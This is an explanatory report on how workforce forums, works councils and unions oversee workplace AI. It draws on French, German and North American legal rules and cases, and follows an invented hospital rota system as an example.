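French companies above a certain size have a social and economic committee, which employees elect. The committee can call in a certified expert when the employer introduces new technology or plans an important change to health, safety or working conditions, according to *Article L2315-94 du Code du travail* (2022), a legal summary from OPPBTP, a building-trade safety body. The committee defines what the expert will examine. The employer can contest both the need for an expert and the committee's choice of expert, according to *Demander une expertise dans le cadre du CSE* (2025), guidance from DREETS Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes, a regional labour authority.

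The committee normally pays 20% of the cost in such cases and the employer pays 80% (OPPBTP, *Article L2315-80 du Code du travail*, 2022). If the committee's budget is too small to cover its share, the employer pays everything, unless the committee has moved surplus money into social and cultural activities in the past three years. Sharing the cost gives the committee a reason not to commission reports it doesn't need, and full employer funding protects committees that are genuinely short of money.

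In September 2025 the committee at the head office of AFM, a French muscular dystrophy charity, voted to hire an expert on the introduction of Microsoft's Copilot 365. *Lettre « Social »* (2026), the newsletter of the technology employers' association Numeum, describes the court case that followed. AFM argued that Microsoft had simply added a chatbot to software the charity already licensed, and that staff were free to ignore it. It also complained that the committee had voted for six expert reports in 15 months. The committee replied that handing part of one's work to software is an important and lasting change, even when it is voluntary, and that AFM had not assessed the psychological risks.

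The Paris court sided with AFM in February 2026 and annulled the committee's decision. The planned trial would last four months, involve volunteers and not be tied to particular tasks or jobs. The committee had made general observations about AI but had not identified a specific effect at AFM. The court added that higher productivity is not in itself a risk to health.

Committees may therefore have to identify a specific effect before they can hire the person best able to find it. The court did have a point about a short, voluntary trial, but the committee would have a stronger case if AFM later made Copilot part of people's jobs. The committee had relied on the rule about important changes to working conditions. CMS's *Copilot 365 n'est pas un projet important* argues that the rule about new technology would not have helped, since it also requires foreseeable effects on work or workers.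 A German works council in the same position would probably have needed to show only that Copilot is AI and that the council's duties required it to assess the tool.

### Ways to supply the competence

A forum can train all its members, let one or two specialise, share experts through a union or hire an outside adviser. Training everyone means no member has to take "95% accurate" on trust. In the hospital group, two eight-hour days for all ten members would take 160 hours. A chatbot can do the arithmetic if confidentiality rules allow members to give it the records. The course should therefore focus on which comparisons to ask for, using the group's own flags as examples. But two days will not teach anyone to test a supplier's model, and members who meet only a few times a year will forget some of what they learned.

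Syndex (2025), a French firm that advises elected staff committees, recommends an AI commission in which some elected members specialise and prepare consultations with the employer. Technicians from the company can join as advisers. Syndex recommends that the commission meet at least three times a year and have training, paid time and a clear remit. It also recommends contacts in management who understand the technology, so they need not come from the personnel department. Relying on a single specialist is cheaper, but the expertise disappears if that person loses the next election, and the other members may stop reading the documents.

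Under an agreement between the German company Merck and its works council, employees who are not on the council can join its committees and working groups and receive training for the task. According to Molina and colleagues, Merck recognised that the council could not handle the coming work alone.

Unions can share expertise between workplaces. IG Metall has a free network of 110 officials and volunteers who already deal with digital technology at work, and who meet twice a year to compare experience and talk to specialists. A union expert who has seen the same rota product in ten hospitals may recognise a fault that each hospital would mistake for a one-off. But meetings twice a year are too infrequent for a forum that has to assess an update within a week, and staff without a union seldom have this option.

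An outside adviser can spend several days on one system and doesn't report to anyone at the hospital, but good advisers are expensive and need time to learn how the wards work. The two sides can also appoint experts together. Molina and colleagues describe an agreement at a German contact-centre company that set up a joint expert group to evaluate software for analysing the workforce. Joint experts save the forum from arguing over two competing reports, but they may avoid conclusions that would annoy either side.

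The hospital group should probably train all ten members, give two of the workforce members further training, and set aside perhaps 15 days a year for an outside adviser. Gerst recommends a similar progression from basic training to internal and external experts, depending on how important AI is in the workplace and what resources the works council has. The workforce side should choose the adviser and may use the 15 days without asking permission each time. The group should pay, but the founding agreement should fix the budget so that management cannot cut it after a critical report. Management could object to an adviser who had a conflict of interest, such as recent work for the supplier, and the neutral chair would rule on the objection.

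### When experts speak for the workers

An adviser who understands a system better than the workforce members do can end up speaking for them. Managers may encourage this, because technical questions are often easier to answer than a cleaner's complaint about losing every weekend. Molina and colleagues report that German works councils rely heavily on outside support to influence AI and tend to take a conservative, defensive approach. Members who depend on someone else's analysis may well find it hard to propose a different system, though the report does not establish that outside support causes the defensiveness.

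Expert advice can also narrow the discussion to what the expert can measure. Suppose the adviser gets the half-day error corrected, and the share of satisfactory shifts wrongly flagged falls to 1% for everyone. Many nurses and porters might still object to software that counts the jobs they do, and a lower error rate would not address that objection.

Some decisions that look technical are really judgements about harm. The adviser might calculate that a lower threshold would remove 30 wrong flags but miss 15 more real cases. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a wrong flag harms an employee and how much a missed case harms patients and colleagues. Elected members are better placed than a statistician to judge this, and their colleagues can vote them out if they get it wrong.

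Doing without an adviser would not put workers back in charge, because they would still face the supplier's engineers and the IT department with nobody on their side who could check the answers. It would be better to limit the adviser's role. The workforce members should write the questions, and one of them should present the findings to the forum. The adviser should have no vote, and should show the two specialist members how to repeat the analysis so that the next analysis takes fewer paid days. If the members cannot explain a finding to the porters in their own words, they should ask the adviser to go through it again before they vote.

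## What the forum is shown, and when

Even a good adviser can only analyse what the forum receives. If the invented hospital group's forum first heard of the rota system after the personnel director had signed a five-year contract, its members might understand every error rate but have little left to influence. They need a list of the systems in use, the same basic facts about each one, and enough time to act on that information.

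### The inventory and the standard description

A system inventory needs only one line per system, giving its purpose, supplier, owner, staff data, affected staff, risk class and next review date. To find systems, the hospital group's head of IT could check purchasing records and the software that connects to the staff database, as well as staff reports. Purchasing records miss functions that suppliers add to software the employer already has, as Microsoft did with Copilot at the French charity AFM. System owners should therefore confirm their entries twice a year and report any new functions.

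Each entry should lead to a standard description of a page or two, often called a card or profile. Using the same headings every time makes gaps easier to spot. Deutsche Telekom's *KI Manifest* (2022), an agreement between the German telecommunications company and its group works council, lists what management must add to the usual IT profile when a system uses AI and affects employees:

- the sources of the data, and how informative and reliable they are;
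- a description of the system or its model;
- how far the system may reach conclusions on its own;
- plans for training it, or experience from training it;
- earlier findings on accuracy, bias and fairness, if there are any;
- plans for evaluating it in use and for dealing with emergencies;
- the parts of the impact assessment that concern AI;
- a proposed risk class, with reasons.

The words "if there are any" matter because a supplier that has never tested for bias has nothing to report. The hospital group's forum should treat missing results as a reason to run a test. Its cards should also state what managers do with the output. For example, "flags low productivity" is incomplete if a ward manager can issue a warning because of a flag.

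### Siemens's cards and committees

D'Ascola (2023) reports in *Mit »AICards« Künstliche Intelligenz sortieren* that the central works council at Siemens, which builds, sells and buys AI, developed "AI cards" to record the benefits and risks of AI systems. Kuttner (2026), a member of that council, explains in *Künstliche Intelligenz, die Herausforderungen sind jetzt!* that the AI Applications Card is now part of the company's compliance process for introducing data-processing systems. Project managers are less likely to forget a card that is part of a process they already follow than a separate form. The hospital group could achieve a similar effect by telling its finance department not to pay for software without an inventory number.

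Siemens has several hundred funded applications of large language models, and its works council divides the work among committees. The data-processing committee looks at performance monitoring and the analysis of personal data, while the committee on the future of technology and work looks at effects on employment. Other committees deal with training and with health and safety. This lets members specialise, but they can miss effects that span more than one committee's subject. In the hospital group, one committee might accept the flags because few people can see them, and another might accept the rotas because nobody loses a job. Both might miss that nurses who refuse extra night shifts get more flags. One member should therefore follow each system through all the committees.

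The cards did not solve the timing problem. *Human-centered AI through employee participation* (Haipeter, Wannöffel and colleagues, 2024) reports that the works council at Siemens was still reacting to AI after its introduction in 2023. In 2026 Kuttner still wanted the law to require a fixed sequence of demonstration, proof of concept, pilot and rollout, and to make employers disclose the effects on employment.

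### Sorting systems by risk

A forum cannot study everything it is shown. The IT committee of Telekom's group works council deals with up to 150 items at a meeting, according to *Gute IT digital mitbestimmen* (Bargmann, 2022). With 150 items, an eight-hour meeting would allow just over three minutes for each.

If the hospital group's inventory listed 60 systems and all five workforce members spent six hours on each, they would need 1,800 hours, almost four times the 480 they have in a year. If they instead gave eight systems this full review, and the two specialist members spent half an hour on each of the other 52, they would need 292 hours, leaving 188 for meetings, updates and complaints.

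Telekom and its works council sort AI systems into five levels, as Haipeter and colleagues describe:

- Level 1 systems have little or no potential to harm employees and need no extra rules.
- Level 2 systems reduce employees' freedom to make decisions, so management has to be open about them and assess the risks.
- Levels 3 and 4 cover systems that could use sensors to detect and process employees' behaviour. They need approval in advance, and the two sides may prohibit them.
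- Level 5 systems could monitor behaviour or performance with consequences for pay. The works council rejects them unless an evaluation can rule out such monitoring.

*Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI* (Ranft and Wannöffel, 2026), a model works agreement from a joint office of Ruhr University Bochum and IG Metall, uses a simpler scheme. It sorts systems into four categories that follow the EU's AI Act: no risk, minimal risk, high risk and prohibited. The agreement requires no further steps for a system that poses no risk. A high-risk system may need its own works agreement.

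Sorting systems by purpose is quick, but software bought for one purpose can later be used for another. German courts instead ask whether a system can monitor employees, whatever the employer intends. Ranft and Wannöffel conclude that works councils have a say over practically all workplace AI. Such a broad legal right is useful, but if the hospital group's forum used the same test to decide what to study in depth, it would be back to reviewing nearly everything.

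The forum could combine the two approaches. Software used for hiring, shifts, pay, monitoring, discipline or dismissal would always get a full review. For everything else, the specialists would read the card and check whether the system stores data about identifiable staff, who can see those data, and whether the system takes over part of anyone's job. If managers could use the data to judge individuals, they would have to remove that possibility or accept a full review. Three of the group's tools might come out like this:

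| Tool | What the forum finds | Review | What would change this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rota system with productivity flags | It sets shifts and can lead to discipline | Full | Removing the flags would narrow the review, but the rota would still need one |
| Alerts about patients who may be getting worse | It records how quickly each nurse responds | Light, if the group removes names from the reports managers see | A manager asks for response times by nurse |
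| Forecast of demand for bed linen | It uses no staff data | Light | The forecast starts to set porters' delivery times |

Management usually fills in the card and has a reason to choose a low class. At Telekom, either side can take a disagreement to a group of eight experts, four from management and four from the works council. The group then proposes its own class, but each side has to vote as a block, so the experts may repeat the disagreement. Under the Bochum model, an AI commission has two members from each side and the company's data protection officer. If the commission ties, it votes again within 14 days, and if it still can't agree, the matter goes to the works council and management.

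The hospital group's forum should let either side move a system up a class, but require a majority of each side to move it down. The higher class would apply during a dispute. Workforce members could abuse this by demanding a full review of every system, but that would use up their own hours.

Some uses may warrant a ban rather than a review. Telekom's framework agreement on IT rules out monitoring individual performance and allows analysis only of anonymised data on groups of more than five employees. The Bochum model also prohibits automated measurement and comparison of employees' performance. Under either agreement, the hospital group would probably have to abandon its productivity flags.

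Kuttner's works council is developing an automated tool to assess AI applications. His slides include a chatbot prompt for reading the documents on a system, identifying what needs the works council's attention and ranking the points by seriousness. A forum could use the ranking to decide what to read first, but should not use it to rule documents out, since a chatbot may miss something that management left out of the card.

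### From proposal to rollout

Suppose the forum had existed before the hospital group bought its rota system. It would have received these documents:

| Stage | What arrives | Who sends it | What members ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | One page on the problem and possible solutions | Head of workforce planning | What is wrong with the present rotas, and could a simpler change fix it? |
| Purchase | Full card, draft contract and the supplier's test results | Personnel director | How does the system treat half days, and who else gets the data? |
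| Pilot | Test plan, then results | Head of workforce planning (plan) and internal auditors (results) | What result would end the project? |
| Rollout | Final card and a list of changes since the pilot | Personnel director | Do the pilot's results still apply? |
| Update | Supplier's notice and a comparison of old and new results | Head of IT (notice) and internal auditors (comparison) | Whose shifts or flags change? |
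| Incident | Report on what happened and whom it affected | Head of workforce planning, or head of IT for a data breach | Has it happened to anyone else? |
| Retirement | Shutdown plan and confirmation that the supplier has deleted the data | Personnel director | What happens to the old flags? |

The most likely failure at the proposal stage is that management has already chosen a product. Kaiser Permanente's managers and unions could not agree on when a project begins, but a regular list of plans avoids some of that argument. Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace*, by Virginia Doellgast and Nell Geiser, describes Telekom's "digital roadmap" as management's list of planned digital projects, which it discusses and eventually negotiates over with the works council. Haipeter and colleagues describe the roadmap as the steps the works council can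 take at each level of risk. A forum needs both the list and the steps. The hospital group's managers could send a list every quarter, as long as they write "software to set nurses' shifts" instead of "workforce optimisation".

Telekom's management must also consult the works council before it buys new technology. The two sides assess the risk to workers and decide whether to prohibit the tool or negotiate over it. The Bochum model requires management to complete the documents on each AI system before the planned purchase and send them to the works council and the AI commission. The AI Act's rule for high-risk systems only requires employers to inform staff and their representatives before use, which could be after the employer has signed the contract.

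Before a purchase, members may have only the supplier's figures to judge by. The hospital group could have asked each bidder to run its software on a past month's shifts, with names removed. That would probably have exposed the half-day error before the group paid for anything.

A pilot can turn into a rollout that nobody approved. The Bochum model limits pilots to three months, and the two sides can agree to extend them once, by up to three more months. They set measures of success, record the effects on work and review the results together. Telekom's agreement on digital collaboration limits centrally planned tests to three months and 100 employees. These limits are sensible, but a rota pilot that ended in July would show little about how the system works in winter, when there are more patients and more staff are ill. The hospital group could run a short pilot and schedule another check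 for January.

During the pilot, the flags should go only to the internal auditors, so that nobody gets a warning because of an untested threshold. Staff on the pilot wards should also help look for problems. Telekom's manifesto requires affected employees to take part in a hazard analysis while a system is being tested or trained.

Telekom relies on trust at rollout. If management and the works council see no need for action in a system's profile, management can launch the system without waiting for a vote, because the framework agreement already provides the consent needed. If the system differs from its profile, the works council can use a veto and start an escalation procedure. If the two sides still cannot agree, the company has to remove the disputed functions. Bargmann reports that works council members doubted that they could trust the employer, and that the veto and the escalation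 procedure made the experiment acceptable to them. Works council members told Haipeter and colleagues that they had rarely used the veto, and then often only because of misunderstandings.

This procedure may not work as well elsewhere. Nearly 80% of Telekom's staff belonged to a union, and German law gave the works council the power to block systems. A forum that can only advise would be unwise to copy the quick launch unless the launch can be undone. At the hospital group, the threshold might also change between the pilot and the launch, so the final card should list every difference between the two.

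### Updates, incidents and complaints

Telekom's works council used to negotiate a separate agreement for each new digital tool, which took too long. It began trying a different approach in November 2018 and made it permanent in March 2021. A framework agreement now sets general rules for all IT systems, and each system's profile records any special arrangements. When a system changes, the council and the company can revise its profile and the relevant rules without starting again. Haipeter and colleagues call these agreements "agile", meaning adaptable.

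Ranft and Wannöffel describe Telekom's Digi-Board, which has equal numbers from each side and meets every four weeks. It rates planned AI systems, can approve or reject them, and can reconsider the ratings of systems already in use. The manifesto also provides for checks under fixed rules and whenever there is good reason. Works councils can demand an extra check if there are signs that a system is developing badly or that someone is using it in breach of the agreement.

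The Bochum model is weaker here. It requires contracts that oblige the supplier to document every modification and update for the employer, and it gives the works council advance notice of process changes. But it sets no date for rechecking a system's category and does not explicitly require a recheck after an update.

Telekom's works council considers a new version unproblematic if neither the functions nor the data processing change. This saves time with ordinary software, but when a supplier retrains a model on newer records, the model's results may change even if its functions don't. The hospital group should therefore also check the results, using the comparison of old and new versions that its auditors run for each update.

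The forum could review the rota system three months after launch and then every year, and systems in the light class every two years. Managers may treat each incident as an isolated mistake, so the forum should agree in advance that any of these events brings a system back sooner:

- an update changes more than 1% of results;
- managers start using the output for a new purpose;
- the system leaves a ward below its minimum staffing;
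- a manager withdraws a warning because the flag was wrong;
- several staff make the same complaint.

The raw number of complaints can be misleading. Ten complaints from 200 agency workers would be a rate of 5%, while 40 from 2,200 nurses would be under 2%. No complaints might mean that people are satisfied, or that agency workers are afraid of losing their next booking. Telekom lets whistleblowers report misuse of AI to the joint expert group or the works council without consequences for their employment. Under the Bochum model, the commission can reject obviously unfounded reports of implausible results. The hospital group's forum should also record the reports it rejects, since one that looks unfounded on its own may seem less so after five similar reports.

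Members can also gather information independently of management. In Social Europe's *Workers’ rights*, Christina Colclough, who advises unions on digital technology, suggests that unions coordinate their members' requests for personal data under EU law. If 200 nurses requested their own flags and agreed to share them, the forum could check management's figures against theirs.

Colclough proposes a model of "co-governance", in which shop stewards help evaluate a system before and after the employer introduces it. They ask whether it serves its purpose, whether it is biased and what trade-offs the two sides have accepted, and they record both the predicted and the actual outcomes. Suppose the personnel director promised that the rota system would cut agency shifts by 10% without changing anyone's share of nights. If agency shifts fell by only 4% and part-timers worked more nights, it would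 be hard to call the project a success with both the promise and the results on record. Colclough offers no example of an employer that has adopted the whole model.

### Tools that nobody submitted

None of these stages would catch shadow use, meaning staff using AI tools the employer has not approved. A ward manager might paste a rota into a public chatbot to find someone for Saturday night, and no purchase or pilot would alert the forum. Ranft and Wannöffel observe that employees often come up with the idea of using AI, and they see this as an opportunity for works councils. An employer that treated every use of an unapproved tool as misconduct would lose that opportunity and teach people to hide what they use.

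The hospital group could announce a month in which staff can report such tools without punishment, provided they stop entering confidential data. The forum would then add the tools to the inventory and sort them like any others. If 30 ward managers were using chatbots to fill shifts, the group would have a good reason to offer them a safe tool. The IT department could also count visits to AI websites by department. Tracking individual employees' visits would be staff monitoring, though, and the forum would have to fully review that too.

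### Switching a system off

The retirement of an AI system is easy to neglect because people are busy with its replacement. Colclough uses "off-boarding" to mean deleting data, and any profiles and predictions, or passing them to others. In Colclough's view, unions should know who receives the data and be able to object to a transfer or even block it. They should at least be able to request deletion when the data have served their original purpose.

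At the hospital group, the supplier might keep years of shift records to train its next product, and old flags might stay in personnel files. But deleting everything at once could also harm staff, since a porter contesting a warning may need the record to show that the flag was wrong. The group should first remove the flags from managers' view, keep the records needed for open cases but restrict access to them, and delete them when those cases end. The forum should keep its reviews and statistics, without names, in case the next supplier proposes the same idea.

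### The cost in time

The hospital group's managers, like Kaiser's, may worry that early review slows adoption. Telekom's old procedure gives that concern some support. The works council's IT committee received long sets of documents, sometimes covering more than 100 items per meeting, and had six weeks to deal with them. Giovanni Suriano, who chairs the committee, told Bargmann that developers came to see the works council as an obstacle just before the finishing line.

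But that procedure was slow partly because the works council became involved late. Doellgast and Geiser argue that consulting the works council before purchase reduced the risk that it would oppose expensive systems Telekom had already bought. Haipeter and colleagues also think the new procedure helps management introduce technology faster. Both accounts are plausible, but neither compares launch times before and after the change. Haipeter and colleagues relied mainly on company agreements and interviews with works council members, and Geiser works for an American union. Early review probably saves time if it prevents a dispute and otherwise slows the launch.

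Deadlines can limit the delay. The hospital group could allow ten working days for a light check and six weeks for a full review, starting when the forum has a complete card. As with the rota panel, management could go ahead if the specialists missed the deadline for a light check. The full review could run while the group compared bids, so it might not delay the purchase. An urgent security fix should go in immediately, and the auditors should complete their comparison within a week.

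Some useful systems would still arrive later. A better rota could spare nurses bad shifts, so a delay can hurt staff as well as management. Waiting six weeks seems reasonable when a system could lead to someone losing their job, but not when it only forecasts bed linen. If full reviews regularly took longer, the group could give the workforce members more than one day a month.

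## What the forum can decide

After a full review, every member of the invented hospital group's forum might agree that the productivity flags are unfair to people who work half days, and ward managers could still receive those flags the next morning. Whether they do depends on the forum's powers, which can range from learning about a system to switching it off:

| Power | What management has to do | What happens if management ignores the forum |
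|---|---|---|
| To be informed | Send the documents | The forum can demand them, in court if the law backs it, but the system keeps running |
| To be consulted | Listen before it decides | The forum can object if management skipped the consultation, but not if management listened and then disregarded the advice |
| To recommend, with a duty to reply | Accept or refuse in writing, with reasons, by a deadline | Silence breaks the rules, but a reasoned refusal does not |
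| To consent | Get the forum's agreement, or a ruling that replaces it, before going ahead | A court or arbitrator can stop the system |
| To halt | Switch off a feature that is already running | Each further day of use is a breach, and staff can contest any warning that results |

A forum can have different powers over different matters, as German works councils do. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, lists the councils' rights to be informed about any AI tool, to be consulted on how planned AI will affect employees, and to give or refuse consent where a tool can monitor them. Even the right to be informed can be enforced, since under the EU's AI Act an employer risks a fine if it starts using a high-risk system without telling the works council.

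A right of consent is most useful before a feature starts, because a deadlock then keeps the feature off. Once the feature is running, it stays on during a deadlock unless the forum can halt it or consented only for a fixed period.

A halt also requires somebody who can carry it out. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report from the AI Now Institute, describes Susan, a fictional nurse based on real nurses' experiences, who spends a week looking for anyone on the staff able to override the AI scheduling system. She finds nobody and works a shift she had asked not to work. The hospital group could find out whether it has the same problem by switching off the flags on one ward for a day. If only the supplier can switch them off, the contract should set a time limit for doing so.

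### German co-determination over monitoring

Section 87(1) no. 6 of Germany's Works Constitution Act gives works councils co-determination over the introduction and use of technical devices that monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The procedure has five steps:

1. **Trigger.** It is enough that a system can monitor employees. Software that records which porter closed each job would qualify. The employer needs an agreement before putting the system into productive use. A works council elected after the system's introduction can still claim the right, as Covington points out.
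2. **Negotiation.** The two sides try to agree on matters such as which data the system collects, who sees them and what managers may do with them. They normally put the result in a works agreement.
3. **Conciliation committee.** If the talks fail, either side can call in this panel. Each side names the same number of members, and a labour court appoints the neutral chair if they cannot agree on one. The employer pays for the proceedings.
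4. **Binding ruling.** The members first vote without the chair. If there is no majority, they discuss the matter again and the chair votes too. The ruling replaces the missing agreement. Either side has two weeks to ask a labour court to overturn it because the committee exceeded its discretion.
5. **Injunction.** If the employer goes ahead without an agreement or a ruling, the works council can ask a labour court to prevent the launch, or to suspend a system already in use until the procedure is complete. A court may also decide that employees did not have to follow instructions based on the system.

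The works council's veto is therefore temporary. The committee can allow a system, with or without conditions, and the chair may side with the employer. Neither side can be sure of winning the committee's vote, so both have a reason to make a sensible offer earlier. However, Covington warns employers that conciliation often delays projects substantially.

Some important uses of AI fall outside no. 6. The hospital group's forecast of demand for bed linen would not trigger it, because the forecast contains no data about staff. No. 6 also does not give a works council a veto over job cuts. If an employer plans a major change to the business because of AI, it must inform and consult the works council and try to agree on how to carry out the change. The works council cannot force an agreement on that, only a social plan, which typically compensates the people who lose out. A German works council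 could block software that counts the tasks porters complete, but it could not block a decision to replace half the porters with delivery robots.

Other parts of the Act fill some of the gaps by giving works councils co-determination over rules on how staff must use AI, over health and safety, and over guidelines for selecting people, for example for redundancy. According to Covington, a general assistant such as Microsoft's Copilot would not normally trigger the right over selection guidelines. It could still fall under no. 6 if it kept logs of what each employee did. A works council's power therefore depends partly on whether software stores personal data, which is a poor measure of the harm it could do.

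These rights may change. Germany's governing coalition wants to make it easier and faster for employers to introduce AI while respecting co-determination, and it expects employers' associations and unions to develop proposals. As of July 2026, Covington could not say which rights the reform would affect.

### What North American contracts provide

In the United States and Canada, a forum's power over AI depends mainly on what a union can win in its contract. Most American workers have no such contract. *Union contracts are becoming HR's AI governance playbook* (Tsipursky, 2026) cites official figures showing that unions represented 11.2% of wage and salary workers in 2025.

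Harvard University's 2026 *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* gives a union very little say over AI. The university may use AI "in its sole discretion", and the union may raise concerns at an existing union-management committee. If AI directly affects members' working conditions, the two sides will discuss it. They will also bargain over its effects, but only as far as federal labour law requires. Effects bargaining might get workers training or severance pay, but the employer still decides whether to use the system.

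The memorandum sets no notice period and no deadline for a reply, so the union may have to find out about a system on its own before it can complain about it. In exchange for withdrawing the AI clause it had proposed for the contract, the union gets a designated place to raise the subject, which Harvard cannot easily refuse to discuss. Kaiser Permanente's task force can also only advise, but its agreement provides for much earlier involvement.

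Microsoft accepted somewhat more at its games company ZeniMax. Tsipursky reports that Microsoft must give notice when AI could affect union members' work, and must bargain over the effects if the union asks.

Journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News have a stronger clause. Their 2024 contract requires 60 days' notice and good-faith bargaining before the company introduces AI tools that materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. AI used in newsgathering must also meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight. According to a press release from their union, NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), an arbitrator found that the company had broken these rules with two products. One published live summaries of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate on the homepage, and the other wrote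 500-word policy reports for subscribers. Nobody edited the output of either product, and both made factual errors.

The journalists filed grievances in August 2024, and the arbitrator ruled 15 months later, on 26 November 2025. The two sides then spent months negotiating a remedy. Politico agreed to shut down the report tool and not to bring back the summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (2026). These accounts come from the winning side, but Politico's leaders told staff that they respected the decision, according to *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'* (Ponsford, 2025).

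As the union describes it, the clause was not a veto. If Politico had given notice, bargained in good faith and had an editor check the output, it could perhaps have launched both tools over the union's objections. The requirement for human oversight let the arbitrator judge how the tools worked as well as whether the company had followed the procedure. An oversight forum's founding agreement could include similar rules, such as a ban on disciplining anyone because of a flag alone.

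The Politico arbitrator interpreted a contract that both sides had signed. In interest arbitration, arbitrators write the disputed terms of a new contract. Ontario uses it for hospitals, where the law forbids strikes. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026) describes an award of 17 August 2026 that covers 14,000 allied health and paramedical staff at 57 hospitals. Their union, OPSEU, wanted the hospitals to give notice whenever they anticipated using AI. The three-member board refused because it considered the contract's existing article on technological change broad enough to cover AI-related changes.

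The union didn't get its clause, but it can quote the board if a hospital introduces AI and says that the old article doesn't apply. Still, that article covers technological change, while the union had asked for notice of any planned use, which might have included small trials. The contract expires in March 2027, so the union can soon ask for the clause again.

Contracts can also limit what AI does without giving anyone power over the software. In October 2026, about 1,500 nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh ratified a three-year contract that includes the hospital's first agreement on AI. The AI agreement is meant to protect staffing ratios and nurses' clinical judgment, according to *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases* (Goldstein, 2026). The article leaves unclear whether the hospital must announce new systems, or what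 happens if it breaks the agreement.

Another part of the Allegheny contract may restrict scheduling software more. The hospital committed to ending forced rotating shifts, which make nurses switch from days to nights within one working week. A rota with such a shift would break the commitment whether a manager or a program wrote it, and a nurse could spot the breach without knowing anything about AI.

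But such rules protect only what they mention. AJMC's *Historic NYC Nursing Strike Ends With 3-Year Contract Wins* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 nurses in New York went back to work in February 2026 after a 41-day strike, with contracts that included enforceable staffing standards. In July, the nurses' union said that Montefiore, one of the three health systems involved, had laid off 12 nurses as a direct result of AI, according to TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026). If the union is right, its contract left the hospital some freedom to replace nurses, much as German law does.

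Nurses won these terms under the threat or pressure of a strike. At Allegheny, 99% of those voting authorised a strike less than two weeks before the nurses ratified the contract. A nurse at Mission Hospital told the trade publication Healthcare Brew that the union "forced their hand through our collective power" to get limits on AI. An oversight forum cannot call a strike, so its decisions can bind management only if a contract or law backs them.

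### One disputed feature in two forums

Suppose the invented hospital group's system checks 10,000 shifts a week. If the auditors' sample is typical, the system wrongly flags about 380 half-day shifts a week. The workforce members want a lower threshold for half days. The head of workforce planning refuses because the supplier would charge for a second threshold, and says ward managers can ignore the mistaken flags. The workforce members reply that ward managers don't have time to find out which flags are mistaken.

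In an advisory forum to which management must reply, the members vote on a recommendation. If the workforce and management have equal numbers, the vote could tie at five to five and the forum would not even give advice, so the rules should let each side send management its own recommendation after a tie. Suppose instead that the medical director votes with the workforce, and the recommendation passes by six to four. The personnel director has 20 working days to reply, during which the system produces about 1,520 more wrong flags for half days. The director then replies that a second threshold is too expensive.

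Management has now done everything the rules require. The forum can ask what the second threshold would cost, compare that with the hours ward managers spend on wrong flags, and recommend the threshold again. It can also take the matter to the chief executive or a union, but the wrong flags will continue unless one of them acts.

A consent-based forum's power depends largely on when the dispute begins. If the pilot reveals the error, the workforce members can withhold their consent and the flags never reach ward managers. A personnel director who wants to start using the system may then be more willing to pay the supplier's fee. If the error appears after the launch, the forum has already consented. Its consent should therefore cover only the version it reviewed and expire after a year, or earlier if an audit finds a serious fault.

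Suppose the consent lapses because of the audit, and the vote on renewing it is five to five. The half-day flags stop while the two sides try to settle the matter. They meet again within ten working days and, if they still disagree, send it to an outside panel with one member from each side and a neutral chair. The panel has 20 more working days to rule. It might let management keep the flags but order a half-day threshold at half the full-day level, or it might accept management's case and let the flags resume unchanged.

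The whole procedure would take six weeks. It would prevent about 2,280 wrong flags, but management would also lose about 600 correct ones. The forum should give the panel both figures.

A consent-based forum can fail too. The workforce members might refuse to renew the flags until management offered better parking, for instance, or management might stay away so that no vote could take place. The founding agreement should require objections to concern the system and its effects on staff or patients, and should let the panel decide the case if one side doesn't turn up.

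### The dispute over a veto

Employers' most common objection to a veto is that it would slow them down. After losing the arbitration, Politico's leaders told their staff, "The media landscape is shifting as we speak, and we must adapt quickly." In *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?* (Phan Nay, 2026), union official Crystal Braunwarth says employers in British Columbia have refused to negotiate about AI at all, arguing that it is "moving too fast" and that nobody knows what it is yet. Braunwarth replies that film workers' contracts there have included AI protections for years.

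Braunwarth has a point, because a rule about what software may do to staff can outlast the software. A rule against issuing warnings based on a flag alone would apply whether the flag came from a fixed threshold or a trained model. But if every update needed consent, the half-day error could continue for weeks after the supplier had fixed it. Consent should therefore apply to new systems, new uses and updates that noticeably change the results for staff, but not to urgent repairs.

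Tsipursky, a consultant who advises employers, argues that how quickly a company buys a tool is a weak indicator of how soon the company benefits from it. Politico, for example, spent more than a year defending two tools that it then gave up. However, Tsipursky has no figures on launch times.

Employers also argue that whoever answers for the results should make the decision. If the hospital group's forum blocked a rota system and a ward ran short of nurses at night, patients' families would blame the hospital, not the porters' representative. This is a serious objection about accountability. A forum that can block a system shares responsibility for what happens without it, and somebody should be able to question the forum about that.

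But responsibility for results doesn't normally give managers unlimited power. A finance director can refuse to pay for equipment without being responsible for the ward that wants it. And the managers responsible for the rota don't work its night shifts or receive its warnings. The forum can meet part of the objection by giving written reasons whenever it withholds consent, so that management and the workforce can hold it to account.

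Unions reply that management ignores advice when it faces no consequences for doing so, which is why the NUHW called Kaiser's proposed committee "toothless". Tsipursky agrees up to a point, telling personnel managers that "Participation without influence quickly becomes theatre." The Politico case supports the unions, since the company disregarded even a binding clause until an arbitrator ruled against it. It is only one case, though, and arbitrators rule only on disputes, so their rulings leave out employers that take advice.

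A veto can also work without anyone using it. Works council members at Deutsche Telekom said they had rarely used theirs. That may be because the two sides trusted each other, or because managers dropped unacceptable features before the works council saw them. Either way, the veto doesn't seem to have halted the company's IT projects.

A veto with no appeal would go too far. Five people could indefinitely keep a useful system from 4,000 colleagues and their patients. The German version is easier to defend because management can take a refusal to an outside panel and win, so a refusal can delay a system that deserves to go ahead but not block it permanently.

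### Reasons, halts and arbitration

A duty to give written reasons is the easiest compromise for management to accept. It works best when management has no good reason for what it is doing. For example, the head of workforce planning would find it hard to explain why a four-hour shift should include as many completed jobs as an eight-hour one. The duty works less well when the two sides want different things. If the porters object to any software that counts their jobs, management can answer that it needs to know how busy they are, which is a good reason, and keep using the software.

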